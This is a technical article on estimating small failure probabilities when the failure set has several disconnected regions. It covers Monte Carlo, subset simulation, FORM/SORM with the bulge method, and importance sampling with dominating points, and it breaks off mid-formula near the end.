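# Estimating the probability of rare failures when the failure regions are small and disconnected

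## Small failure probabilities and why they are hard to estimate

In statistics and engineering, rare-event estimation deals with events too improbable to observe in a practical number of trials, such as a bridge collapsing in a storm, a neutron passing through a thick shield, or an AI system acting harmfully after behaving well in every test. An analyst with a simulator of the system can run it many times on random inputs and count the failures, but this takes too many runs when failures occur once in a million. Rare-event methods therefore steer the simulation towards failure and correct the estimate accordingly. They work well when failure can happen in only one way. If there are several separate ways, a method can find one, miss another, and give an estimate far below the true probability with a narrow error bar.

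Structural engineers long dealt with uncertainty by requiring a structure's capacity to exceed the demand on it by some ratio, called a safety factor. Der Kiureghian recounts in *Structural and System Reliability* that they at first set this ratio by judgement, without explicitly considering how much loads and strengths vary. Max Mayer in 1926 and Alfred Freudenthal in 1947 were among those who proposed deriving it from probability theory instead. Allin Cornell laid the foundation for probabilistic design codes in 1969. In 1974 Hasofer and Lind fixed a flaw in the early methods, which gave different answers when an engineer rewrote the same problem in a different algebraic form. Masanobu Shinozuka, a student of Freudenthal, did much to bring simulation into the field.

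Stan Ulam, John von Neumann, Nick Metropolis and their collaborators developed the Monte Carlo method for neutron diffusion and other problems of mathematical physics, according to Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*. Radiation shielding is a rare-event problem because shields are designed to let almost nothing through. If one neutron in a million crosses a shield, an analyst who simulates a million neutrons can expect to see only one crossing.

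### The failure set and its probability

Let x = (x₁, …, x_d) stand for the uncertain inputs of a system, such as its loads, dimensions and material strengths, and let f(x) be their joint probability density. Engineers summarise the outcome of a simulation in a *limit-state function* g(x), which is positive when the system is safe and zero or negative when it fails. For a tall building, g might be the largest permissible displacement of the roof minus the displacement that the simulator computes. The *failure set* F contains all inputs with g(x) ≤ 0, and the quantity of interest is

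p = P(g(X) ≤ 0) = ∫_F f(x) dx.

(Some authors, including Zuev, give g the opposite sign.) Each connected piece of F is a *failure region*, and F may have several.

The integral is hard to compute because F is not known explicitly. Checking whether a single x belongs to F requires running the simulator, which for a building or a bridge is usually a slow finite-element model that divides the structure into many small elements and solves for all of them together. Numerical integration on a grid is impractical because it takes nᵈ runs with n grid points for each of the d inputs. Zuev notes that a d of about 1,000 is not unusual in this literature, since a load that varies over time contributes a separate input for every time step.

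Most methods begin with a change of variables to *standard normal space*, in which every input is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. For an input that is already normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the change is u = (x − μ)/σ. For any other continuous input with cumulative distribution function H, it is u = Φ⁻¹(H(x)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Dependent inputs take more work. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, give the two usual choices: the Rosenblatt transformation when the analyst knows the full joint distribution, and an approximation called the Nataf distribution when only the individual distributions and their correlations are available. An exact change of variables relabels the points without altering p. What it buys is a simple density,

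φ(u) = (2π)^(−d/2) exp(−|u|²/2),

which depends only on the distance |u| from the origin. The most likely failures are therefore the ones nearest the origin, and engineers call the locally nearest points of the failure boundary *design points*.

### What it costs to count failures

The obvious estimate is to draw N independent inputs from f, run the simulator on each, and divide the number of failures by N. This is *crude Monte Carlo*. Write 1_F(x) for the indicator that equals 1 when x fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the average of N such indicators. Each has mean p, so the estimate is right on average. Each also equals its own square, which makes its variance p − p² = p(1 − p). The average of N independent indicators then has variance p(1 − p)/N, and dividing its standard deviation by p gives the *relative error*, which engineers call the coefficient of variation:

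relative error = √(p(1 − p)/N) / p = √((1 − p)/(pN)) ≈ 1/√(pN) for small p.

The expected number of failures in N runs is pN, so a relative error of 10% takes about 100 observed failures. At p = 10⁻⁶, this requires N = (1 − p)/(0.01p), or about 10⁸ runs, which is about 190 years of computing at one minute per run. *Variance based sensitivity analysis for Monte Carlo and importance sampling reliability assessment* (2020) gives the rule of thumb that estimating a failure probability of 10⁻ⁿ takes 10ⁿ⁺² simulations. Zuev reports that the reliability literature considers probabilities down to about 10⁻⁹, which would require a thousand times as many runs as 10⁻⁶.

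Still, the error of crude Monte Carlo, unlike that of more efficient methods, does not depend on the number of inputs or the shape of the failure set. The method samples every failure region in proportion to its probability, so it does not favour any one region. Zuev calls it very robust and says that analysts often use it to check other methods. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) points out that nearly all sampling methods for rare events either build on it or contain it as a step. If a crude run produces no failures, the estimate is zero and the error formula cannot be applied, though the run still supports an upper bound on p.

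### Two ways to need fewer runs

*Importance sampling* draws from a different distribution, the *proposal distribution*, under which failure is common, and weights each draw to correct for the change. If the proposal distribution has density q, multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral gives

p = ∫ 1_F(x) · (f(x)/q(x)) · q(x) dx = E_q( 1_F(X) · w(X) ), with weight w(x) = f(x)/q(x).

The analyst draws N inputs from q, adds up the weights of those that fail, and divides by N. For a single standard normal input u with failure above 4, p = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, and crude Monte Carlo needs about 3.2 million runs for a 10% error. If the analyst draws instead from a normal distribution with mean 4, half the draws fail, each with the small weight exp(8 − 4u), and about 450 runs give the same accuracy. The identity requires q to be positive wherever f is positive inside the failure set, a condition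 that *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) states in terms of the supports of the two densities. If q is zero on a whole failure region, no draw lands there, and the average converges to the probability of the remaining regions as N grows. A normal proposal distribution is positive everywhere and so always meets the condition, but a few thousand draws from it may still miss a particular region.

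The alternative is to approach the rare event by stages. For nested sets F₁ ⊃ F₂ ⊃ … ⊃ F_m = F,

p = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(F_m | F_{m−1}),

and each factor can be large even when p is tiny. Zuev's illustration is a run of m heads in m tosses of a coin, where p = 2⁻ᵐ but every factor is ½. In *subset simulation*, the best-known engineering version, F₁, F₂ and so on are the sets where g lies below a threshold, and the algorithm lowers the threshold in steps until it reaches zero. A probability of 10⁻⁶ becomes six factors of 0.1. If the draws at every stage were independent, about 5,400 per stage, or some 32,000 in all, would bring the relative error to 10%. Real draws are not independent and the true cost is higher, but the saving remains very large. Zuev ran the method on a problem with p = 10⁻¹⁰, in which a system with two inputs fails when their sum exceeds 9, and obtained 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰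 from 9,100 draws. Crude Monte Carlo with as many draws would almost certainly have returned zero. The failure set there was a single half-plane, which is about as easy a shape as there is.

Estimating the later factors requires draws from f restricted to an intermediate set F_k, which usually can't be made directly. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* makes them by a random walk. Starting from a point in F_k, called the seed, the algorithm proposes a random candidate near the current point. It rejects any candidate outside F_k and accepts any other with probability min(1, f(candidate)/f(current point)). After a rejection, the walk stays where it is and the current point counts again. In the long run, a chain that can reach all of F_k visits each part in proportion to its probability under f. This long-run distribution is the chain's *stationary distribution*. Successive points are correlated, so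 they carry less information than the same number of independent draws. A chain that starts from an atypical seed also needs a *burn-in* period before its points follow the stationary distribution. More importantly, a chain that moves in small steps can hardly get from one failure region to another, because the candidates in between lie outside F_k and are rejected.

### How a failure set comes apart

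Failure sets often have several regions. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, describe multiple failure modes as common in applications including structures, energy systems and aerospace.

The most obvious cause of separate failure regions is a series system, in which the failure of any component brings down the whole system. If component i has limit-state function gᵢ, the system's limit-state function is g = min(g₁, …, g_k), and its failure set is the union of the components' failure sets. A single component can have the same effect if it can fail in more than one way, such as through excessive stress or excessive displacement (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026, *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*). One standard test problem, the four-branch series system, takes the minimum of four functions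 of two inputs, so that failures lie in all four diagonal directions from the origin. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) uses a version in which p is about 5.6 × 10⁻⁹.

Loads that push equally in both directions produce failure regions in mirror-image pairs. *Surface decomposition method for sensitivity analysis of first-passage dynamic reliability* (Xian, Cheung and Su, 2025) treats linear structures under random forces with mean zero, a common model for wind, waves or earthquakes. The response of such a structure at one instant is a·u, where a is a fixed vector and u is the vector of standard normal inputs. Suppose the structure fails when the response passes a threshold c in either direction. The failure set at that instant is then two half-spaces, a·u ≥ c and a·u ≤ −c, separated by a safe slab. Each has probability Φ(−c/|a|), so a method that finds only one returns half the true value.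 Since Xian and colleagues count a crossing by any critical response at any time step as failure, the full failure set is a union of many such pieces. Curved boundaries can have the same symmetry. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) discusses g = β²/2 − u₁u₂, where the system fails if the two inputs are large and have the same sign. The two failure regions lie on opposite sides of the origin, both at distance β.

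Because of resonance, a structure shakes hardest when the load's frequency is close to one of the structure's natural frequencies, so failure can depend on an uncertain stiffness falling within a certain band rather than being extreme. Au, Papadimitriou and Beck (1999), in *Reliability of Uncertain Dynamical Systems with Multiple Design Points*, studied structures with a tuned mass damper, a suspended weight whose frequency engineers match to the structure's so that it absorbs the motion. They found several design points that contributed significantly to the failure probability, plausibly because a structure can fall out of tune with its damper by being either stiffer or softer than planned.

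In a whole plant or vehicle, separate failure regions may correspond to different accidents. For example, a reactor may overheat because a pump stops or because a pipe breaks. Gradually changing the inputs from one accident to the other means passing through either normal operation or a state with both faults, which is rarer than either fault alone.

### An example with two regions

The smallest problem of this kind has two inputs, u₁ and u₂, both independent and standard normal. The system fails if u₁ exceeds 4 or if u₂ exceeds 5. Breitung used it as a counterexample to subset simulation, and others have since adopted it as a test. Its probabilities follow directly from the normal distribution:

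| Region | Probability | Share of p | Failures expected in 10⁸ crude runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ > 4 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.1% | 3,167 |
| u₂ > 5 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.9% | 29 |
| Either | 3.20 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% | 3,196 |

Kanjilal and Bect made 10⁸ crude runs and obtained 3.19 × 10⁻⁵, which differs from the exact value by much less than the 1.8% relative error that the formula gives for that many runs. Technically, the two half-planes form one connected set, since they overlap in the corner where u₁ exceeds 4 and u₂ exceeds 5. But the corner has a probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹², too small to affect any figure in the table or to let a random walk cross between the half-planes, so they can be treated as two regions.

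The value of p depends only on where g changes sign, so min(4 − u₁, 5 − u₂) would do as the limit-state function. Breitung chose g = min(g₁, g₂) with a kink in each part:

- g₁ = 4 − u₁ for u₁ > 3.5, and 0.85 − 0.1u₁ otherwise;
- g₂ = 0.5 − 0.1u₂ for u₂ > 2, and 2.3 − u₂ otherwise.

The failure set is the same, but near the origin g₂ falls ten times as fast with u₂ as g₁ does with u₁. Following decreasing values of g can therefore lead a method to the second region, which holds less than 1% of the failure probability. Missing that region makes the estimate less than 1% too low, but a method that finds only that region returns 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ even if its measurement is exact, which is about 1/111 of the true value.

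## Locating the most likely failure points

Engineers often estimate p without sampling, by finding the design point nearest the origin and approximating the failure set around it. This works because the standard normal density falls so quickly with distance that most of the failure probability usually lies close to the nearest part of the boundary. The *first-order reliability method* (FORM) replaces the boundary there with a plane, and the *second-order reliability method* (SORM) with a curved surface. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) describes the two as perhaps still the most important results behind modern design codes. In the theory of large deviations, which studies exponentially small probabilities, the counterpart to the design point is called the dominating point. *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage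 Collapse* (2026) shows that for normal inputs the first-order large-deviations formula coincides with FORM.

### A plane at the nearest point

FORM has four steps:

1. Transform the inputs to standard normal space.
2. Among all points with g(u) = 0, find the one nearest the origin, u*. Its distance β = |u*| is the *reliability index*.
3. Replace the boundary with the plane that touches it at u*.
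4. Report the probability beyond the plane, Φ(−β).

To see where Φ(−β) comes from, let α = u*/β be the unit vector pointing at the design point, so that the plane is α·u = β. Since α has length 1, α·u is a standard normal variable, and it exceeds β with probability Φ(−β). This is the exact failure probability if the true boundary is a plane. An index of 4.75 corresponds to a failure probability of about one in a million.

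Nearly all the work is in step 2. A common search algorithm computes g and its gradient ∇g at the current point u, treats g as linear, and moves to the point nearest the origin at which the linear version equals zero:

u_new = ((∇g·u − g) / |∇g|²) ∇g.

It then repeats the calculation from the new point. Full steps can overshoot or cycle, so the open-source program FERUM adjusts the length of each step (Bourinet, 2010, *FERUM 4.1 User's Guide*). The search ends when g is close enough to zero and the gradient is close enough to parallel with the line from the current point to the origin.

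Barbato, Gu and Conte (2010), in *New Multidimensional Visualization Technique for Limit-State Surfaces in Nonlinear Finite-Element Reliability Analysis*, say the search typically takes 10 to 100 evaluations of g, nearly regardless of how small p is. Its advantage over crude Monte Carlo shrinks when there are many inputs, because each gradient then takes more computation. Barbato and his co-authors warn that getting the search to converge can be very hard in practice.

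### Correcting for curvature

SORM keeps the design point and accounts for how the boundary bends there. With two inputs, rotate the axes so that v points towards the design point and w runs along the plane. Near the design point the boundary is approximately v = β + κw²/2, where the curvature κ is positive if the boundary bends away from the origin. For a given w, failure has probability Φ(−β − κw²/2), which for large β is close to Φ(−β) exp(−βκw²/2). Averaging over w, which is standard normal, gives

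p ≈ Φ(−β) / √(1 + βκ).

With d inputs there are d − 1 principal curvatures, and each contributes a factor of this form. The formula, which Breitung derived in 1984, requires second derivatives of g. Barbato and colleagues think computing the full matrix of these derivatives may require too much computation for a detailed structural model with many inputs. They point to an algorithm that finds the largest curvatures first and can stop before finding the rest.

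The correction can be large. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) includes a test problem in which failure occurs above the wavy boundary x₂ = 5.5 − x₁/4 + sin(5x₁). The failure set extends towards the origin in narrow tongues. FORM at the nearest tip, where β = 4.367, gives 6.29 × 10⁻⁶, about five times the true value of 1.217 × 10⁻⁶, because the tangent plane cuts off a much larger region than the tongue. The curvature formula at the same tip gives about 6.2 × 10⁻⁷, half the true value. Most of the missing probability lies in the neighbouring tongues, which have their own design points.

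### What happens at the wrong point

Both methods use g only near the point where the search ends. In the two-region example, where the system fails if u₁ exceeds 4 or u₂ exceeds 5, the design points are (4, 0) and (0, 5). With Breitung's kinked g, the iteration starts at the origin, moves to (8.5, 0) and then to (4, 0). FORM returns Φ(−4), which is less than 1% too low.

If the iteration starts from (0, 1.5) instead, g₂ is 0.80 and g₁ is 0.85, so g equals g₂ there. The iteration moves to (0, 2.3), then to (0, 5), and stops. At (0, 5), g is zero and the gradient lies along the line to the origin, so both convergence tests pass. The boundary is flat there, so SORM makes no curvature correction, and both methods return Φ(−5), which is too small by a factor of 111.

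### Raising a bulge around each point found

Der Kiureghian and Dakessian published a remedy in 1998. After finding a design point u*, the analyst adds a bump to g that makes the surrounding points count as safe, and searches again. The bump, or *bulge*, is

B(u) = s (r² − |u − u*|²)² within distance r of u*, and zero elsewhere.

The bulge has radius r = γβ, and s sets its height so that the boundary at u* moves outward by roughly δβ. The next search uses g + B. If it finds another point, the analyst adds a bulge there too and searches again. Bourinet gives the recommended values as γ = 1.1 and δ = 0.75.

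In the two-region example, a bulge around the wrong point (0, 5) has a radius of 5.5, so it doesn't affect the other design point, which is 6.4 away. The iteration starts again from (0, 1.5), which previously led to the error. It first moves up to about (0, 3.5), where the bulge turns it back across the origin to (0, −5.4). It then goes to (8.5, 0) and settles at (4, 0), the design point of the dominant region.

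### Adding up the contributions

With m design points in hand, the analyst treats them as the components of a series system. Each design point contributes the half-space αᵢ·u ≥ βᵢ beyond its tangent plane, and the estimate is the probability of the union of these half-spaces:

p ≈ 1 − Φ_m(β₁, …, β_m; R).

Here Φ_m is the probability that m correlated standard normal variables all stay below their βᵢ, and the matrix R holds their correlations, ρᵢⱼ = αᵢ·αⱼ. For two points, the formula reduces to Φ(−β₁) + Φ(−β₂) minus the probability of the overlap. It is exact in the two-region example.

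Der Kiureghian and Dakessian tested their method on a parabola with two standard normal inputs, g = 5 − x₂ − 0.5(x₁ − 0.1)². The offset of 0.1 puts the two design points at different distances from the origin, 2.91 and 3.09. Bourinet gives the reference probability as 3.02 × 10⁻³ and the estimate from the nearer point alone as 1.83 × 10⁻³. *Use the FORM algorithm in case of several design points*, a tutorial for the open-source statistics library OpenTURNS, uses the bulge method to find both points. The farther one adds 9.87 × 10⁻⁴, for a total of 2.82 × 10⁻³. Applying the curvature formula to each term raises the total to 2.99 × 10⁻³, about 1% below the reference.

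An analyst who already has a separate limit-state function for each way of failing does not need to search for further points. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) treats a frame under a horizontal load with four known collapse mechanisms. Running one search per mechanism and combining the results as a series system gives a failure probability of 5.57 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 5.32 × 10⁻⁴ from 10⁸ crude Monte Carlo runs. A simulator that returns a single value of g for the whole structure does not identify the separate mechanisms.

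Engineers have applied the bulge method to models of that kind. *Metamodel-based importance sampling for structural reliability analysis* (2011) reports that the method found four most likely failure configurations for the buckling of a cylindrical shell roof. For structures with tuned mass dampers, Au and colleagues start from an asymptotic approximation that includes every known design point, then refine it by importance sampling. An earlier conference paper, *Treatment of Multiple Design Points in Reliability Methods* (1998), applies this approach to a ten-storey building with such a damper.

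### Spurious points

A bulge can also create design points that do not exist. At its foot, the raised boundary rejoins the original one, and the join may be locally nearest to the origin even though the original boundary has no design point there. Trần and Staat (2014), in *Uncertain Multimode Failure and Limit Analysis of Shells*, encountered this with a frame that can collapse in three ways. The frame can sway sideways, its beam can give way, or both can happen together, which they call the frame mode. The inputs were the horizontal load, the vertical load and the yield stress of the material. They used γ = 0.4 and δ = 0.3 and ran five searches:

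| Search | β | Φ(−β) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.083 | 1.02 × 10⁻³ | Sway mode |
| 2 | 3.240 | 5.98 × 10⁻⁴ | Frame mode |
| 3 | 3.461 | 2.69 × 10⁻⁴ | Beam mode |
| 4 | 3.307 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ | Spurious |
| 5 | 4.070 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | Spurious |

The spurious points could be recognized by their distance to the earlier points. The fourth point was 1.218 from the sway point, just inside that bulge's radius of 1.233, and the fifth was inside the bulges around both the frame and beam points. The value of β would not have been enough to identify them, since the fourth point is closer to the origin than the genuine beam mode. Trần and Staat then stopped searching, because in practice searches had ended at spurious points only when no genuine ones remained. Nobody has proved that this holds in general.

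The bulge's radius matters too. With the recommended γ = 1.1, the first bulge would have had a radius of 3.39. Based on the coordinates that Trần and Staat report, the frame and beam points are 1.54 and 2.99 from the sway point, so the bulge would have covered both and might have displaced or hidden them. A small radius avoids this but leaves more of the original boundary near u*, where the next search could converge.

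Trần and Staat combined the three genuine points using upper and lower bounds that need only the probabilities of single modes and of pairs. The bounds put p between 1.40 × 10⁻³ and 1.43 × 10⁻³, so the nearest point alone accounts for a little under three quarters of the total. Trần and Staat point out that the bounds enclose the first-order approximation, and the true probability may lie outside them. Their second-order estimate for the frame mode is 1.10 × 10⁻³, nearly twice the first-order value in the table, which suggests that the narrow range is misleading.

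### Two equally likely regions

In the product example, g = β²/2 − u₁u₂, the two design points are exactly (β/√2, β/√2) and (−β/√2, −β/√2). A search cannot start from the origin because the gradient of g is zero there, so it must start elsewhere, and the starting point determines which design point it reaches.

At each point the boundary bends away from the origin with curvature κ = 1/β. The curvature formula therefore gives Φ(−β)/√2 per point, or √2 Φ(−β) for both. The exact probability is

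p = (1/π) ∫ K₀(t) dt, from t = β²/2 to infinity,

where K₀ is a standard function, the modified Bessel function of the second kind of order zero. Breitung gives the exact probability as K₀(β²/2)/π, but that is the density of the product u₁u₂ at β²/2, and the probability is the integral of this density. His conclusion is unaffected, since both expressions approach √2 Φ(−β) as β grows. For β = √12, or about 3.46, the results are:

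| Method | Estimate | Ratio to exact value |
|---|---|---|
| First-order, one point | 2.66 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.72 |
| Second-order, one point | 1.88 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.51 |
| First-order, two points | 5.32 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.44 |
| Second-order, two points | 3.76 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.02 |
| Exact | 3.70 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |

With only one point, the more careful method gives the worse answer. FORM overstates the region it found, which partly makes up for the region it missed, and SORM removes that accidental compensation. An analyst who saw the estimate drop from 2.66 to 1.88 × 10⁻⁴ might reasonably take the lower figure for the better one. (With |u₁u₂| in place of u₁u₂ there are four design points, and one alone gives about a quarter.)

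### Are there more points to find?

In *Reliability analysis*, Rackwitz (2001) wrote that problems with several critical points are less rare than one might wish and that usually "the most difficult part is to know whether such a problem exists at all" (quoted by Breitung). According to the OpenTURNS documentation for *class MultiFORM*, which implements the bulge method, the search can fail and the list of design points may be incomplete.

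The usual precaution is to restart the search from different places. If a restart reaches a new point, one evaluation of the original g confirms that it is on the failure boundary. A restart that returns to a known point is much weaker evidence that no others exist. If each random start has probability q of leading to an undiscovered point, n independent restarts all miss with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. So when 30 restarts find nothing new, q is unlikely to be above 10%. But a small q doesn't imply that the undiscovered region contributes little to p, because q depends on the shape of g throughout the safe set, whereas p depends only on where the boundary lies.

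In the two-region example, about 7.5% of starts drawn from the standard normal distribution lead to (0, 5), and almost all the rest lead to (4, 0). Twenty restarts have a 21% chance of missing (0, 5), but this would matter little because that region holds under 1% of p. If g stays the same near the origin and its slopes change only beyond u₁ = 3.5 and u₂ = 2, so that failure occurs at u₁ = 5 or u₂ = 4, the same 7.5% of starts lead to (0, 4), whose region holds 99% of p. Twenty restarts still have a 21% chance of missing it, in which case all twenty give the same estimate, which is 111 times too small.

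## Choosing an importance-sampling distribution

Design points also help an analyst decide where to sample. The standard importance-sampling method uses a closely related set of points, called *dominating points*. It places one shifted copy of the input distribution at each dominating point and samples from the mixture. According to the theory behind this method, omitting one of these points can make it worse than crude Monte Carlo. Some researchers think this warning is too strict, because the harm may come from draws so improbable that they will never occur in practice.

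### Tilting and the rate function

*Exponential tilting* multiplies a density f by an exponential factor and rescales it:

f_s(x) = f(x) exp(s·x − μ(s)), with μ(s) = log E[exp(s·X)].

The vector s sets the direction and strength of the tilt, and the mean of the tilted distribution is the gradient of μ at s. For a standard normal input, μ(s) = |s|²/2 and the tilted distribution is normal with mean s, so tilting just shifts the mean. An exponential variable with mean 1 becomes one with mean b if s = 1 − 1/b.

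The same function μ determines how improbable an outcome is. The *rate function* is

I(y) = the largest value of s·y − μ(s) over all s.

The average of n independent copies of X falls near y with probability roughly exp(−nI(y)), ignoring factors that change more slowly than exponentially. To the same precision, the probability that the average falls in a set depends only on the point of the set where I is smallest. For standard normal inputs, I(y) = |y|²/2, so this is the point nearest the origin.

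The theory deals with a family of problems in which failure becomes rarer as a parameter γ grows. When failure depends on an average of n variables, γ is n. When the failure set is fixed and the inputs are normal with standard deviation σ, γ is 1/σ². In standard normal space, the whole failure boundary then moves outward in proportion to √γ.

Let Z equal a draw's weight if the draw fails and zero otherwise. Its mean is p, so its second moment E[Z²] is at least p². A proposal distribution is *asymptotically efficient* if log E[Z²] / log p tends to 2 as γ grows. For crude Monte Carlo, this ratio is 1. With an asymptotically efficient proposal, the number of draws needed for a given relative error grows more slowly than any exponential in γ. *Efficient large deviation estimation based on importance sampling* (Guyader and Touchette, 2021) credits most of these results to James Bucklew and John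 Sadowsky, and mentions cases where the number of draws need only grow as √γ.

A proposal that makes failure common can still estimate its probability poorly. When failure means that a single standard normal input exceeds 4, a proposal with mean 4 needs 450 draws for a 10% error. Moving the mean to 6 raises this to about 3,200, and moving it to 8 raises it to about 1.1 million, even though nearly every draw then fails. Most of the failure probability lies just above 4, and few draws from a proposal centred at 8 land there, so the estimate depends on a few draws with very large weights.

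### Failures on the far side

Suppose the analyst shifts standard normal inputs to a design point u* at distance β from the origin. The weight of a draw is exp(β²/2 − u*·u), and the second moment works out to

E[Z²] = exp(β²) × P(failure when the inputs are centred at −u*).

The second moment therefore depends on failures near −u*, where the proposal almost never draws samples. The shift is asymptotically efficient only if every point of the failure set is at least 2β from −u*.

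Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, give a simple case that breaks this condition. Let X be normal with mean 0 and variance γ, and let the system fail if X/γ is above 1 or below −2. If the analyst tilts only towards 1, the relative second moment E[Z²]/p² grows as √γ exp(3γ/2).

With γ = 16, the system fails when a standard normal input is above 4 or below −8. The lower region has a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is negligible next to that of the upper one. But with a proposal centred at 4, including the lower region raises the number of draws given by the variance formula from 450 to about 3 × 10¹³, nine million times as many as crude Monte Carlo needs. All of this increase comes from draws below −8, which the proposal produces with probability 2 × 10⁻³³. The problem disappears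 if the lower threshold is −12 instead of −8, because the lower failures are then far enough from −4, the mirror image of the proposal's centre.

Paul Glasserman and Yashan Wang published a more striking counterexample in 1997, which Bai and his co-authors reuse. Each step of a random walk is Y = A − B, where A is normal with mean 1.5 and variance 1, and B is exponential with mean 1. The rare event is |S_m| ≥ 1.5m, where S_m is the sum of m steps. Each step has mean 0.5, so the sum is more likely to reach 1.5m than −1.5m. The rate function is 0.290 at 1.5 and 0.704 at −1.5. A tilt of s = 0.618 gives each step a mean of 1.5.

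With this tilt the second moment does not just fall too slowly, it goes to infinity. Direct calculation gives

E[Z²] = exp(m(μ(s) + μ(−s))) × P(|S_m| ≥ 1.5m under the opposite tilt).

Under the opposite tilt, each step has mean −1.74, so the last factor tends to 1 and E[Z²] grows as exp(0.863m). At m = 100, E[Z²] is about 10³⁷, whereas the second moment for crude Monte Carlo is p, about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Glasserman and Wang avoid this by estimating the two sides separately, each with its own tilt, and adding the results. The combined estimator is asymptotically efficient.

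### One tilt for each dominating point

Sadowsky and Bucklew worked out in 1990 which points a proposal must cover. A *dominating set* is a set of points a₁, …, a_r on the failure boundary with three properties:

1. For each aᵢ there is exactly one tilt sᵢ that makes aᵢ the mean.
2. Every failure point x lies in at least one of the half-spaces sᵢ·(x − aᵢ) ≥ 0.
3. No point can be dropped without breaking the second property.

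For standard normal inputs, sᵢ = aᵢ, and the half-space lies beyond the plane through aᵢ perpendicular to the line from the origin to aᵢ. The point aᵢ has the smallest I in its half-space. One dominating point is *more significant* than another if its I is smaller, which for standard normal inputs means it is nearer the origin.

Dominating points are often, but not always, design points. A design point is unnecessary if the half-spaces of other points already cover the failures around it. If the boundary bends around the origin, a dominating point may lie at the edge of an earlier half-space, where the boundary's distance from the origin has no local minimum. The set of dominating points may also be infinite. If the system fails everywhere outside a circle around the origin, no finite number of tangent half-planes covers the failure set.

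Deo and Murthy (2023), in *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks*, a tutorial on financial and operational risk, reduce the recipe to two steps: find the dominating points, then draw from a mixture with one tilted distribution centred at each. To see why it works for normal inputs, let component i have share αᵢ of the draws and let βᵢ = |aᵢ|. The mixture's density is at least αᵢ times that of component i, so

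weight(u) ≤ (1/αᵢ) exp(βᵢ²/2 − aᵢ·u).

In the half-space of aᵢ, aᵢ·u is at least βᵢ², so the weight is at most exp(−βᵢ²/2)/αᵢ. Every failure is in one of the half-spaces, so no failing draw has a large weight. The second moment is at most the sum of exp(−βᵢ²)/αᵢ², and the nearest point dominates this sum as γ grows. This bound decays at the same exponential rate as p², as asymptotic efficiency requires.

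In the two-region example, the dominating points are the two design points, (4, 0) and (0, 5). An equal mixture of distributions shifted to these points needs about 980 draws for a 10% error, roughly double the number needed for the region u₁ > 4 alone. With a shift to (4, 0) only, the variance formula gives about 2.5 × 10¹¹ draws for the same error.

### Searching for the points in order

The definition suggests a search procedure in which the analyst finds the failure point with the smallest I, removes its half-space from the failure set, and repeats this on what remains until nothing is left. This finds the points in order of significance. Like the bulge method, it pushes each new search away from earlier results, but it removes a half-space instead of a ball.

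Each step requires a global minimum, which is rarely available for a black-box simulator but is available for some neural networks. A network built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero, is linear on each of many pieces of its input space. Finding the nearest misclassified input is then a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Given enough time, a solver can prove that no nearer misclassified input exists.

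Bai and colleagues used this search on a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The network had two layers of 20 ReLU units and about 95% test accuracy. They took an image that it classified correctly, added independent normal noise to each of its 784 pixels, and asked how often the noise would change the network's classification. After a week of computing, the search had found 100 dominating points and was still not finished, so a method that needs all of them is impractical for a problem of this size.

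### Letting the tilt depend on the state

For processes that unfold in time, Paul Dupuis and Hui Wang developed schemes that replace a fixed mixture with a new tilt at every step, chosen based on the current state of the process. In Glasserman and Wang's random walk, suppose the sum is s after i steps. To end at 1.5m, the remaining steps must average (1.5m − s)/(m − i), and the rate function measures how unlikely that average is. The analyst does the same calculation for −1.5m and tilts towards the more likely endpoint.

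At the start, the walk is more likely to reach the upper side than the lower. If it has drifted to −0.5m halfway through, the remaining steps would have to average 4 to reach the upper side or −2 to reach the lower side. The probabilities of these averages decay exponentially at rates of 4.42 and 1.01 per step, so the lower side is now more likely. A fixed tilt keeps pushing upwards, and any walk that still ends on the lower side receives an enormous weight. A state-dependent tilt switches direction, which makes the lower exit likely for such a walk and keeps its weight moderate. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, regard state-dependent schemes as more accurate but much harder to implement, and argue that a fixed tilt is often good enough.

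### The case for using only the most significant points

Bai and colleagues argue that variance, the traditional criterion for judging proposals, is the wrong one. An analyst wants an estimate that is close to p with high probability. Low variance guarantees this through Chebyshev's inequality, but it is not necessary. In the example with failures above 4 and below −8, the variance is enormous because of an event that will not happen in any feasible run, and without that event the estimate is very close to p.

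They therefore define the *minimal relative discrepancy* of an estimate p̂ as the smallest δ for which |p̂ − p| exceeds δp with probability at most ε. An estimator is *strongly probabilistically efficient* if this discrepancy tends to zero for every ε with a number of draws n that grows subexponentially in γ. It is *weakly probabilistically efficient* if the discrepancy stays below 1 in the limit. An estimator that always returned 1% of p would meet the weak definition, with a discrepancy of 0.99, so the definition is looser than their description of it as getting the magnitude right.

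Their main theorem divides the failure set into two parts with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Let q₂ be the probability that a draw from the proposal lands in the second part. Strong efficiency follows from three conditions:

- p₁/p tends to 1;
- the proposal is asymptotically efficient for the first part alone;
- n·q₂ tends to zero, so that probably none of the n draws lands in the second part.

The discrepancy is then at most

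√( Var(Z₁) / (n p₁² (ε − n q₂)) ) + p₂/p,

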